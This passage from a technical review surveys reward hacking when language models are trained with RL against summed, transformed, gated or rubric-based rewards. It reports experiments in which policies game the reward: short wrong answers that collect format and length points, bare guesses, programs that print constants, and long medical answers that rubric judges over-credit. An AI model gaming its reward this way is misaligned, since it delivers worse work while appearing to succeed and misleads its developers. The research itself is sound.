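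For the combined reward, a response won if it beat the starting policy's median on both attributes. Transformed sums outperformed the best of nine weighted raw sums, both under PPO and in best-of-n with n up to 191. They did better even at low KL, where the policy had little opportunity to hack the reward, so the team attributes that part of the advantage to the "and" effect. The gap was much larger at high KL. The test favored the transform somewhat, because the winning condition closely matched the transform's purpose, and the larger reward model that judged the combined results was trained on the same preference dataset as the proxies.

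Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, transformed low and high harmlessness scores differently before adding the helpfulness score. Their best settings doubled harmlessness scores below zero and replaced each score r above zero with log(1 + r). The resulting policy won 75% of the harmlessness comparisons that did not end in a tie and 52% of the helpfulness ones against a policy trained on the plain sum.

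In this test, preventing very low scores mattered more than limiting high ones. Without the extra penalty on low scores, the policy became much less helpful because it began to avoid answering questions. Removing the flattening of high scores changed the results only slightly.

### Rewards with an upper and lower limit

The log-sigmoid reward has an upper limit of zero but no lower limit. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, argue that a reward should be bounded on both sides, because extreme rewards make PPO's value function hard to train. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), uses the probability itself:

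reward = σ(r − r_ref)

They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma policy with PPO against a single overall score. The table shows how often a judge model preferred the policy's responses to the starting policy's, after adjusting for length:

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Unmodified reward | 0.1% |
| Clipping to one standard deviation around the running average | 0.0% |
| ODIN | 0.0% |
| Log-sigmoid transform | 47.6% |
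| Averaging the weights of five reward models | 60.7% |
| Rescaling by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% |

The log-sigmoid transform avoided the collapse seen with the unmodified reward, but it did not prevent hacking. ODIN failed here, contrary to its original results, and produced the longest responses of all. Clipping may have failed because its limits rise along with the policy's scores.

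The reward model's predicted preferences matched the judge's verdicts reasonably well up to a probability of about 0.8, then became less reliable. During a second pass through the data, PAR kept its high win rate, while the two next-best methods declined. However, Fu and colleagues found that PAR did little to improve the best policy reached during training. Its main benefit was keeping the policy good for longer, so developers did not have to stop training at exactly the right moment.

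PAR may work less well than the log-sigmoid transform for combining attributes. A response with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.99 has the same PAR total as one with two probabilities of 0.5. With the log-sigmoid transform, the totals are −4.6 and −1.4, so the second response scores much higher. Fu and colleagues did not test PAR on combined attributes.

GRPO can also undo saturation because it standardizes rewards, which can make a small gap count as much as a large one. In a GRPO test with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the win rate fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 without PAR and ended near 0.62 with it, so PAR slowed the hacking but didn't stop it. Fu and colleagues suggest that PAR helps less here because GRPO has no value function for it to stabilize.

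*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) adapts saturation to GRPO by standardizing each score separately and then giving less weight to scores with little room left to improve. The weight depends on how close a score is to its maximum, but the score may start to mislead at a different point.

### Judges that can veto a response

Another approach keeps a learned score but pays it out only if the response passes a set of checks. Xu, Helenowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Perfect Blend*, call their version Constrained Generative Policy Optimization (CGPO). They argue that a single early stopping point is impractical because each reward model has its own flaws. Their method uses different judges, reward models and KL limits for different tasks. In its policy-gradient form, the reward is

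σ(r − r_baseline) if the response passes every judge, and 0 if it fails any

Here r_baseline is the score of a fixed response to the same prompt. The method also reduces the reward as a response becomes much more likely than under the reference policy. It has no Lagrange multipliers to tune. The judges include unit tests for programs, known answers for mathematics problems, and language models that check factual claims.

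Xu and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for 600 steps. Without examples in the prompt, the model initially scored 51% on MBPP, a set of basic programming problems. Its accuracy fell to 0.2% under PPO with a single reward model and rose to 63% under CGPO. With four examples in the prompt, both policies scored 62%, so the PPO policy could still write working programs when given examples.

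When the team removed all the judges, CGPO's scores on programming problems without examples also dropped sharply after about 180 steps. Bounding the learned reward with a sigmoid did not prevent this. But the judges also supplied unit tests and correct answers, which the PPO baseline did not receive, so the comparison is better evidence for reliable checks than for a particular way of combining them. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (2025) later used CGPO to train models to correct their own reasoning.

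A stricter version drops the learned score. The *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward equal to the lowest of three pass-or-fail scores, for format, length and diversity. A response gets the reward only if it passes all three checks, and exceeding a requirement adds nothing. The drawback is that when every response in a GRPO group fails at least one check, the policy gets no information about which came closest.

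## How a sum lets easy attributes replace hard ones

A policy can raise a combined reward while its answers get worse, even if every score in the sum is accurate. Suppose a reward gives one point for a correct answer, one for the right format and one for staying within a length limit. Almost any response can meet the format and length rules, but correct answers are hard to find. A policy that always writes short, correctly formatted, wrong answers earns two points out of three. If careful reasoning often breaks the format or exceeds the limit, the policy can gain reward by reasoning less carefully.

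### Different responses with the same total

In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) observed this during training. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on 10,000 mathematics problems. A program gave each response three scores, and the reward was their sum. Accuracy was 1 if the final answer matched the reference. Format was 1 if the response consisted of a marked reasoning section followed by a marked answer section. Length was 1 for up to 2,800 tokens and fell to 0 at 3,000.

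If the scores are listed in the order correctness, format, length, a correct response that breaks both other rules has the profile (1, 0, 0), and a wrong response in the right format might have the profile (0, 1, 0). Both earn one point, so training treats them as equally good. Points for format and length are also easier to earn, so the policy learns to collect them first. Once most of its responses have the profile (0, 1, 1), a group of eight samples may contain no correct answer for GRPO to reinforce, which makes recovery difficult.

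Between steps 35 and 40, the average total rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. Format and length together gained about 0.70 points, roughly four times what accuracy lost. Responses also became much shorter. The policy increased its total quickly this way, but it would have earned more, three points per response, by answering correctly and following both rules.

The model's average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks fell from 55.9% before training to 37.5% after. On AIME, a set of 30 difficult competition problems, it fell from 26.0% to 6.8%.

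The collapse depended on the model and the optimizer. Under PPO, the same sum left average accuracy at 54.3%. DeepSeek-Math-7B, which started at 8.5%, improved to 15.9% under GRPO. Most of these figures come from single training runs.

Yuan and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they trained models to answer questions using retrieved passages. The reward gave equal weight to correctness and to how well the citations supported the text. On ELI5, a set of questions that need long explanations, the citation score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 38.9 to 71.7, while its correctness score fell from 21.7 to 14.8. One response in these experiments cited the passage that named the right person, Rob Davies, but the response described a government department and never gave his name.

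### Giving more weight to lagging scores

One remedy is to change the weights as training proceeds. Yuan and colleagues' method, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), tracks a running average of each score and sets its weight in proportion to the product of three factors:

shortfall = softplus(5 × (average of all scores − average of this score))

volatility = 1 + standard deviation of this score / average of this score

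progress = softplus(−5 × recent change in this score)

The softplus function, log(1 + e^z), is close to zero when z is very negative and close to z when z is large. The constants are the ones the team used for mathematics. A score gets more weight if it is lower than the others, varies widely or has stopped improving. The team then scales the weights to average 1.

For example, suppose accuracy averages 0.1, format and length both average 0.9, all three are pass-or-fail, and none of the averages has changed recently. The weights become 2.84 for accuracy and 0.08 for each of the others. A wrong answer that meets the format and length rules now earns 0.16 instead of 2, and a correct answer that breaks both rules earns 2.84 instead of 1.

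The team compared AMRP with two simpler rules from *DRBO*, by Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025). One gives more weight to scores with low averages, and the other to scores that have recently improved the most. The table shows averages over the three mathematics benchmarks:

| Weights | Accuracy | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 |
| Equal | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
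| More for low scores (DRBO) | 43.5 | 97.0 | 96.9 |
| More for improving scores (DRBO) | 51.2 | 95.6 | 95.5 |
| AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 |

AMRP was the only method that improved on the original model's accuracy, but it did worse than the others on format and length. The average of the three scores is 66.8 for AMRP and 75.4 for equal weights, so AMRP is better only if accuracy matters more than the other two. AMRP favored accuracy because accuracy was lagging, not because its formula ranks accuracy above format and length.

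Fixed weights that favored accuracy helped less. With a weight of 1.5 for accuracy and 0.75 for each of the other two attributes, accuracy reached 45.9%. Under those weights, a correct answer that breaks both rules gets the same reward as a wrong answer that follows both.

AMRP also improved results on the citation task, raising the Llama model's ELI5 correctness score to 65.3 and its citation score to 77.0. In mathematics, it outperformed equal weights in every setting that Yuan and colleagues tried, but average accuracy ranged from 54.5% to 60.7%, and some settings barely improved on the model's accuracy before training.

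DRBO's own experiments showed smaller gains. Chen, Gao and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B to answer questions with citations. On the ASQA question set, equal weights gave an average score of 46.1, and the two DRBO rules gave 47.1 and 47.6. On ELI5, giving more weight to low scores gave 31.7, slightly below the 32.6 from equal weights. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) offers other ways to adjust the weights, based on gradients or on the range of trade-offs the policy has reached.

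### Why the easy behavior wins

In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues use a simple model to show when a combined reward favors the wrong behavior. The model has two pass-or-fail scores, a primary one such as correctness and a secondary one such as brevity. The policy chooses an easy action, a hard action, or a third action that always fails both scores. With probability η, the easy and hard actions each pass both scores. Otherwise, the easy action passes only the secondary score, while the hard action passes the primary score with probability ρ and fails both the rest of the time.

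Suppose ρ is 0.9, η is 0.1 and the reward is the average of the two scores:

| Outcome | Reward | Chance with easy action | Chance with hard action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets both scores | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Meets only the secondary score | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Meets only the primary score | 0.5 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Meets neither score | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |

The easy action earns 0.55 on average and the hard action 0.505, so the easy action leads by 0.045. But suppose the developer's true reward is 0.9 × primary + 0.1 × secondary. The easy action is then worth only 0.19 and the hard action 0.83. The small lead comes from the hard action's occasional failures:

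lead of the easy action = (1 − η) × (1 − ρ) × reward for meeting one score

The lead is positive whenever η and ρ are both below 1. Li, Woo and colleagues proved that GRPO's average updates then move the probability of the easy action toward 1 from any starting policy. The theorem covers every rule that treats the two scores interchangeably, never lowers the reward when a score rises, and gives a higher reward for meeting one score than for meeting none.

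The theorem gives the direction of training but not its speed. In the example above, a policy that starts by choosing the hard action 45% of the time and the easy one 5% of the time first moves toward the hard action. It then takes about 10,000 updates to choose the easy action 99% of the time. The team's language-model experiments ran for only 500 steps, but correctness was much harder to achieve in them than in this example.

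Whether this is reward hacking depends on how much the developer values each attribute. If the true reward gives the primary score weight w_P and the secondary score a smaller weight w_A, the policy hacks the averaged reward when ρ × w_P is greater than w_A. If the developer valued brevity as much as correctness, the easy action would be better. The average can therefore misrepresent how much each attribute matters even when both scores are accurate.

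### Rewarding easy scores only when the hard one is met

Li, Woo and colleagues propose giving credit for secondary scores only when a response meets the primary one. They call this Trust-Anchored Gating (TAG). With one secondary score and the setting they used in their main experiments, it is

reward = primary × (1 + secondary) / 2

A response earns 0 if it fails the primary score, 0.5 if it meets only that score and 1 if it meets both. In the example, the easy action now earns 0.10 and the hard action 0.505. A second theorem shows that average GRPO updates lead to the hard action from any starting point if ρ is above 0 and η is below 1.

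The team tested the gate on mathematics problems with a secondary score for responses shorter than 200 tokens. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B, where pass@4 is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in four attempts:

| Reward | pass@4 | Average length in tokens | Responses both correct and short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.076 | 497 | 0.3% |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 11.8% |
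| Sum of correctness and brevity | 0.220 | 9 | 20.7% |
| Gated reward | 0.581 | 175 | 33.2% |

The policy trained on the sum gave guesses with no reasoning. Of the three trained policies, it still had the highest average of the two scores, which training on the sum was meant to raise. It averaged 0.60, compared with 0.57 for the policy trained on the gated reward and 0.35 for the one trained on correctness alone.

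Training may have favored brevity especially strongly here because the team limited responses to 512 tokens. The original model's responses averaged 497 tokens, so many were probably cut off before reaching an answer. The sum lowered accuracy less in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model with a limit of 4,096 tokens and a brevity threshold of 512. That model answered 57.9% of problems correctly after training on the sum, 66.3% with the gate and 70.8% with correctness alone.

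The team also tried a deliberately flawed secondary score that rewarded any negative final answer, although only about 5% of the problems had one. After training on the sum, Qwen3-4B gave negative answers almost every time, and its pass@4 fell to 0.041. With the gate, pass@4 was 0.632.

On programming tasks, the secondary score rewarded fast programs. Pass@4 was 0.593 with a reward for correctness alone, 0.350 with the sum and 0.595 with the gate. Training on the sum produced some programs that printed a constant without reading their input.

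In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues had already tested this gate, using a length score that counted only for correct answers. Adding it to the correctness score gives totals of 0, 1 and 2, which produce the same GRPO advantages as TAG's 0, 0.5 and 1. With the gate, the 7-billion-parameter model they trained with GRPO improved from 50.2% to 53.3% on AIME, but the share of its responses over the length limit rose from 2.1% to 29.2%.

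### Why smaller weights and other rules failed

GRPO can cancel the effect of lowering the secondary score's weight, a change that seems simpler than adding a gate. Suppose a group of eight responses contains no correct answer and one negative answer. Because GRPO standardizes the rewards, the negative answer's advantage is 2.65 whether negative answers earn 0.1 or 0.5. On hard problems, where correct answers are rare, a small weight therefore pushes the policy as strongly as a large one.

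Li, Woo and colleagues compared several rules on two sizes of Qwen3. The table shows pass@4:

| Rule | Brevity, 1.7B | Brevity, 4B | Negative answers, 1.7B | Negative answers, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.481 | 0.634 |
| Equal weights | 0.138 | 0.220 | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| 0.9 correctness, 0.1 secondary | 0.202 | 0.213 | 0.040 | 0.616 |
| Minimum | 0.142 | 0.219 | 0.387 | 0.051 |
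| Lagrangian | 0.140 | 0.222 | 0.035 | 0.040 |
| Gate | 0.453 | 0.581 | 0.494 | 0.632 |

The small weight worked in only one of the four cases. On the smaller model, the team tried weights from 0.1 to 0.5 for negative answers, and lower weights delayed the collapse but did not prevent it.

The Dr. GRPO variant doesn't divide by the spread, so the weight does not cancel. In the two-score model, it leads to the hard action whenever the ratio of the secondary weight to the primary weight is below ρ. The language-model experiments used this variant only with equal weights, and it collapsed on both sizes of Qwen3. A smaller secondary weight might therefore work better, though it would have to be low enough for the hardest problems.

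If the reward is the minimum of the two scores, a response earns it only by meeting both. In the two-score model, that happens with probability η under either action, so the policy has no reason to prefer the hard action. With the brevity score, a correct answer that is too long also earns nothing. Qwen3-4B's bare guesses were right about a fifth of the time, so guessing may have been the quickest way to earn any reward.

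The Lagrangian rule adapts the constrained training of Moskovitz and colleagues. Its reward is correctness plus an adjustable weight times the secondary score, and the weight falls once more than half of the responses meet the secondary score. The weight reached zero within about 20 steps, leaving correctness as the only reward, but the policies did not recover. This supports Yuan and colleagues' argument that a shortcut can persist once it dominates the samples. However, Li, Woo and colleagues' version set no minimum for correctness, while the original method constrained every score.

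The log-sigmoid transform loses its "and" effect when scores are pass-or-fail. Each transformed score can take only two values, so passing on either attribute adds the same amount, and after standardization the result is identical to a plain sum. A KL penalty did not solve the problem either. With a coefficient of 0.01, the policies still collapsed, and with a coefficient of 1, they learned almost nothing.

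The team did not test AMRP, which could initially give a flawed score more influence. Before training, 6.8% of the smaller Qwen model's answers were correct and 0.7% were negative. With Yuan and colleagues' settings for mathematics, AMRP would use those averages to weight the negative-answer score about three times as heavily as correctness. The weights would shift back toward correctness as negative answers became common, but perhaps too late to prevent a collapse.

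The collapse did not happen in every case. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a brevity score, accuracy was between 55% and 62% under the sum and 62.7% under the gate. Rewarding correctness alone gave 76.6%, so both ways of rewarding brevity lowered accuracy substantially.

### Choosing the primary score

A gate needs a primary score. Developers often know which score matters most, but Li, Woo and colleagues also propose a way to choose it automatically. They train a separate copy of the model on each score for 300 steps and measure how far each copy drifts from the original. The score that causes the least drift becomes the primary one.

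The reasoning is that shortcuts tend to be behaviors the original model almost never produces, such as answering every problem with the same negative number, so learning one should move the policy far from the original model. The team measures this drift as the KL divergence per token on text that the trained copy writes. On Qwen3-4B, the brevity score caused a drift of 4.18, compared with 1.01 for correctness. Across the eight comparisons on the two Qwen models, the secondary score caused 2.8 to 23 times as much drift as correctness, so the method chose correctly every time.

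Measuring the divergence on the original model's text works less well, because that text rarely contains the new behavior. If a policy moves 5% of its responses to a new behavior and otherwise stays the same, this version of the divergence cannot exceed 0.051, however strange the behavior is. Using this version on Qwen3-4B would have led to choosing brevity over correctness.

The team acknowledges that low drift does not guarantee that a score reflects what the developer wants. If the original model almost always does well on a score, GRPO has little to reinforce, so training on that score should cause little drift. For example, most HelpSteer2 responses were already coherent, so the method might choose a coherence score over a correctness score.

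### Standardizing each score separately

Another group of methods keeps the sum but standardizes each score first. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) showed that ordinary GRPO mostly follows the scores that vary most. When the scores are uncorrelated,

correlation between a score and the advantage = standard deviation of the score / standard deviation of the total

If two scores have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the advantage are 0.20 and 0.98, so the policy barely responds to the first. Standardizing each score before summing, as MO-GRPO does, makes both correlations 0.71.

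The team tested this on translation from English into Japanese, with one score for accuracy and another for how easy the Japanese was to read. Under GRPO, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model learned to write simple English, which scored highly on the readability formula. A judge model preferred its output to the original model's 35.6% of the time, compared with 68.8% for MO-GRPO. In a similar test with Chinese, 68.7% of GRPO's outputs were not in Chinese, compared with 5.6% of MO-GRPO's.

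Fixing the readability score gave GRPO most of the benefit of MO-GRPO. When Ichihara and colleagues added a penalty for output that was not in Chinese, GRPO produced such output only 1.2% of the time. The judge preferred its translations to those of the original model 71.5% of the time, compared with 74.0% for MO-GRPO. The original readability scores were clearly flawed, so these experiments combine the effects of a faulty score and an imbalance between scores.

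GDPO also standardizes each score within its group, then rescales the combined advantages across the whole training batch. Liu, Dong and colleagues report that it generally outperformed GRPO on tool use, mathematics and programming. In one mathematics test with a limit of 4,000 tokens, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 29.4% on AIME with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO. During training, its accuracy kept improving with GDPO but began to fall after about 400 steps with GRPO.

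With both GDPO and GRPO, the model improved on the easy score first. It almost fully satisfied the length rule within about 100 steps, while its correctness fell. Qwen3-4B's AIME accuracy dropped from 63.7% before training to 56.9% with GDPO and 54.6% with GRPO, although far fewer responses exceeded the length limit.

Li, Woo and colleagues' results contradict the claim that MO-GRPO consistently avoids reward hacking. On Qwen3-4B, MO-GRPO's pass@4 was 0.217 with the brevity score and 0.021 with the negative-answer score, no better than the plain sum. They did not test GDPO, but its extra rescaling does not change the order of responses within a group.

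Standardizing each reward separately can even favor a rare shortcut. Suppose four answers in a group of eight are correct and non-negative, and only one of the wrong answers is negative. The plain sum gives all five the same advantage, 0.77. MO-GRPO gives the wrong negative answer 1.65 and each correct answer 0.62, because dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies the advantage from a rare success.

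Yuan and colleagues' results are more favorable. With equal weights, GDPO ended at 52.5% average accuracy in their mathematics test, above GRPO's 37.5% but below the original model's 55.9%. Adding AMRP's adaptive weights raised GDPO to 57.2%.

Some of the disagreement may come from differences in how often a response can meet both scores. In the two-score model with ρ at 0.9, MO-GRPO moves to the easy action when η is 0.1. When η is 0.2, it stays with the hard action if the policy starts close to that action. GDPO's limit of 4,000 tokens and Yuan and colleagues' limit of about 3,000 left room for many correct solutions, while Li, Woo and colleagues' threshold of 200 tokens left much less room.

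### From programmed checks to attribute heads

Most of the rewards in these experiments are programmed checks, such as matching an answer, counting tokens or timing a program, and some are deliberately flawed. The experiments show what can happen under a summed reward when one score is much easier to raise than another, but they are only indirect evidence about learned attribute heads.

In one test with attribute heads, Yuan and colleagues trained policies on HelpSteer2 prompts using ArmoRM's scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence. With equal weights, Qwen3-4B's average score on new prompts rose from 57.9 to 78.9 out of 100, compared with 79.5 under AMRP. All three scores improved under equal weights, so the policy did not visibly sacrifice one for another.

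The same ArmoRM heads supplied both the training reward and the final evaluation scores, so those scores cannot show whether the policy had hacked the heads.

Yuan and colleagues attribute AMRP's small advantage here partly to the strong correlation between the three scores, which left little imbalance to correct. Correlation makes it harder for a policy to raise some scores while letting another fall, but correlated scores may also share errors.

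A gate would not correct those errors. In mathematics, the primary score comes from checking the answer against a known solution, but a learned correctness head can score a false answer as correct, and the gate would then let the secondary scores count too.

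## Training against long lists of criteria

Rubric rewards divide quality more finely than any set of attribute heads, and a single prompt can have thirty criteria written for it. Even so, researchers looking for hacking found policies that met more criteria while their answers got worse. Some of this happened because judges credited content the answers did not contain. The rest came from what the criteria left out and from adding up separate verdicts, and researchers disagree about which of those two matters more.

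### Rubrics compared with single scores

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In their simplest baseline, the judge gave each response an overall score from 1 to 10 without seeing any criteria. The best rubric reward beat this baseline by up to a relative 31% on HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations with physician-written criteria. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, the gain was up to 7%.

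A smaller experiment shows where the gain came from. The team trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others:

| What the judge received with each response | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| Criteria that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Criteria that people wrote | 34.8% |
| Criteria that a model wrote with a reference answer | 35.9% |

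A reference answer alone produced about two thirds of the gain from the best criteria, so much of the benefit may come from telling the judge what a good answer contains. In every row, the judge returned a single overall score. When Gunjal and colleagues had it check each criterion separately and added up the results, the policy did somewhat worse overall. Their results therefore support showing criteria to a judge more than scoring each criterion separately. A fixed list of generic criteria, the version most like HelpSteer2's five attributes, also did worse than criteria written for each prompt.

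Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, compared rubrics with trained reward models. They wrote checklists of yes-or-no questions for 130,000 user instructions. A 72-billion-parameter judge scored two responses to each instruction on every item, with help from small programs where code could check the item. They labeled the response with the higher weighted average as the better one. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better response in each pair more probable and the worse one less probable.

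The table gives results on two tests of following detailed instructions. The IFEval column is the strict score for whole prompts:

| Source of the preferences | IFEval | InFoBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| Skywork, a scalar reward model | 68.0 | 82.0 |
| ArmoRM | 70.2 | 83.5 |
| Judge, one overall score | 68.9 | 76.1 |
| Judge, average of four fixed qualities | 69.1 | 80.0 |
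| Judge, checklist | 72.6 | 84.1 |

Checklists were the only source that improved the model on all five of the team's benchmarks, although Skywork did much better on AlpacaEval, a test of general conversation. In the last three rows, which used the same judge, scoring four qualities worked better than giving one overall score, and checklists worked better still. This is some evidence that finer division helps a judge choose between responses. But the checklist method had other advantages, including the programs and a filter that kept only pairs with a large difference on at least one item.

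This experiment put little optimization pressure on the scores. All the pairs came from the starting policy, so the judge never scored responses from a policy trained on its scores. Even so, in early runs the policy sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself. Viswanathan and colleagues dealt with this by adding the same requirement to every checklist, that the response answer directly and contain no off-topic material.

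### When judges credit missing content

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues studied policies under much heavier optimization. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on about 12,500 medical prompts and about 19,800 science prompts. In each domain, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the same responses on the same criteria.

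Before training, the two judges compared with the panel's majority as follows:

| Judge | Agreement, medical | Agreement, science | Undeserved credit, medical | Undeserved credit, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 75.8% | 10.3% | 19.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 92.1% | 4.8% | 5.5% |

At these rates, GPT-4o-mini would wrongly credit about three criteria on a 30-criterion rubric in medicine and about six in science, before the policy had learned anything about the grader's weaknesses.

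With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising after the panel's score had leveled off, and the whole panel rejected a growing share of the newly earned credits. The medical policy's HealthBench score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. With the strong judge, it reached 31.9% and ended at 31.6%. The weak judge gave about seven times as many undeserved credits as the strong one. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the weak judge in the same way.

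The team used language models to sort 53,447 undeserved credits into three kinds. The examples here are invented:

| Judging error | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | The criterion requires a drug's dose and its side effects, and the response gives only the dose | 36.0% |
| Treating an implication as a statement | The criterion requires advice to see a doctor today, and the response only calls the symptoms serious | 34.6% |
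| Matching too loosely | The criterion requires a particular drug interaction, and the response discusses interactions in general | 29.4% |

These shares were nearly the same for both judges, in both domains and throughout training. Splitting compound criteria into single requirements might prevent many errors of the first kind, but the other two kinds can occur however short a criterion is.

The panel's verdicts can also be wrong. When the team compared all these models with medical and science experts, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts about as well as the panel's members did, so some of the credits that only the panel rejected may have been deserved.

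In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) tested judges more directly by deleting content. They took 1,000 responses that a judge had credited on some criterion and had GPT-5.5 remove everything the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so in 69.8%. In one example, a criterion required asking where the patient lived, and the judge accepted a response that only mentioned that guidelines differ between regions.

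One remedy gives each criterion three scores, for whether the response satisfies it, contains the required content and supports it with evidence, and uses the lowest. The full method raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, by 6 to 20 percentage points over GRPO with an ordinary judge. The method also revised the criteria during training and added a second reward, so the gain cannot be credited to the lowest-score rule alone.

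### Better rubric scores, worse answers

A more accurate judge did not solve the whole problem. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the medical policy trained with the strong judge with the original model's answers on 500 prompts. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it did not.

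The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without seeing the rubric:

| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Answers nearly tripled in length, from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. They made more factual claims, and more of those claims were wrong. All three panel members gave the trained policy lower overall ratings.

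The rating instructions probably made the reversal larger, because they required the panel to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That standard is reasonable for medical advice, but it heavily penalizes the kind of answer the rubric had encouraged.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues attribute the decline to what the criteria covered. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that penalize errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. Listing what an answer should include is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, but the share of error and unwanted-content criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

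The policy also improved most on criteria that were easy to meet. The success rate for safety disclaimers, which can be the same on every prompt, rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. For specific factual statements, which made up about half of the total weight, it rose from 21.1% to 33.7%. This resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result on omitted attributes, except that the rubric included faults but gave them little weight.

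On HealthBench prompts, the same policy's overall rating fell by only about a quarter of a point. HealthBench's criteria are more balanced, with 22.5% of the weight on faults, and verdicts with and without the rubric agreed on more of its prompts (58.5%, compared with 27.8%). But the policy had trained on the original, unbalanced rubrics in both cases, so the smaller decline reflects different prompts and does not show that training on balanced rubrics would prevent the problem. The team did not retrain with different weights or more criteria for faults, and it ran each configuration only once.

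### The same criteria as one score or many

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) offers another explanation, that adding up separate verdicts causes the damage. The team trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medical rubrics and measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the ordinary HealthBench score, based on criteria specific to each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria agreed by physicians, which the team kept out of training. One of these criteria requires that an emergency referral be clear and not buried in a long answer.

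Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Answers became almost four times as long. The trained policy replied to the message "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that conversation.

The team then changed the reward while leaving the wording of the criteria alone. The table shows averages over three training runs:

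| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Separate verdicts, added up | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Groups of criteria that must all hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Separate verdicts, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Separate verdicts, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |

Requiring answers to meet groups of criteria together recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and asking the judge for a single score recovered nearly 40%. Making answers 42% shorter recovered almost none of it, so length alone does not explain the loss. A strong KL penalty brought appropriateness back to 49.3 but left coverage only slightly above its starting point.

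The whole-list result is the most direct comparison so far between one score and many, because both versions used the same criteria, prompts, judge and optimizer. In earlier comparisons, scalar and attribute models learned from different labels. Here the judge read the full list in both versions and returned either a verdict on each criterion or a single score from 1 to 10. The single score gave better results on both measures. With an 8-billion-parameter policy, appropriateness was 62.5 for the untrained model, 29.5 after training on per-criterion verdicts and 47.6 after training on the single score, so the single score recovered more than half of the loss.

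Coarser scoring was therefore harder to game than finer scoring in this test. A scalar reward model might not do as well, because the judge was still given about thirty written criteria. The result does suggest that the criteria helped by guiding the judge, as in the results of Gunjal and colleagues, and that splitting the reward among the criteria was harmful.

The measured loss depends on the judge model. The figures above come from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which agrees with physicians slightly less than physicians agree with one another. A judge from the same family as the training judge recorded a loss of 8.2 points, compared with 28.1 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

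### Testing a reward before training

The team also found the weakness without training a policy. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts and measured how each edit changed the reward, on a scale where the maximum is 100:

| Edit | Added verdicts | Groups | One score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +1.4 |
| Recommend a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −4.5 |
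| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −1.2 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

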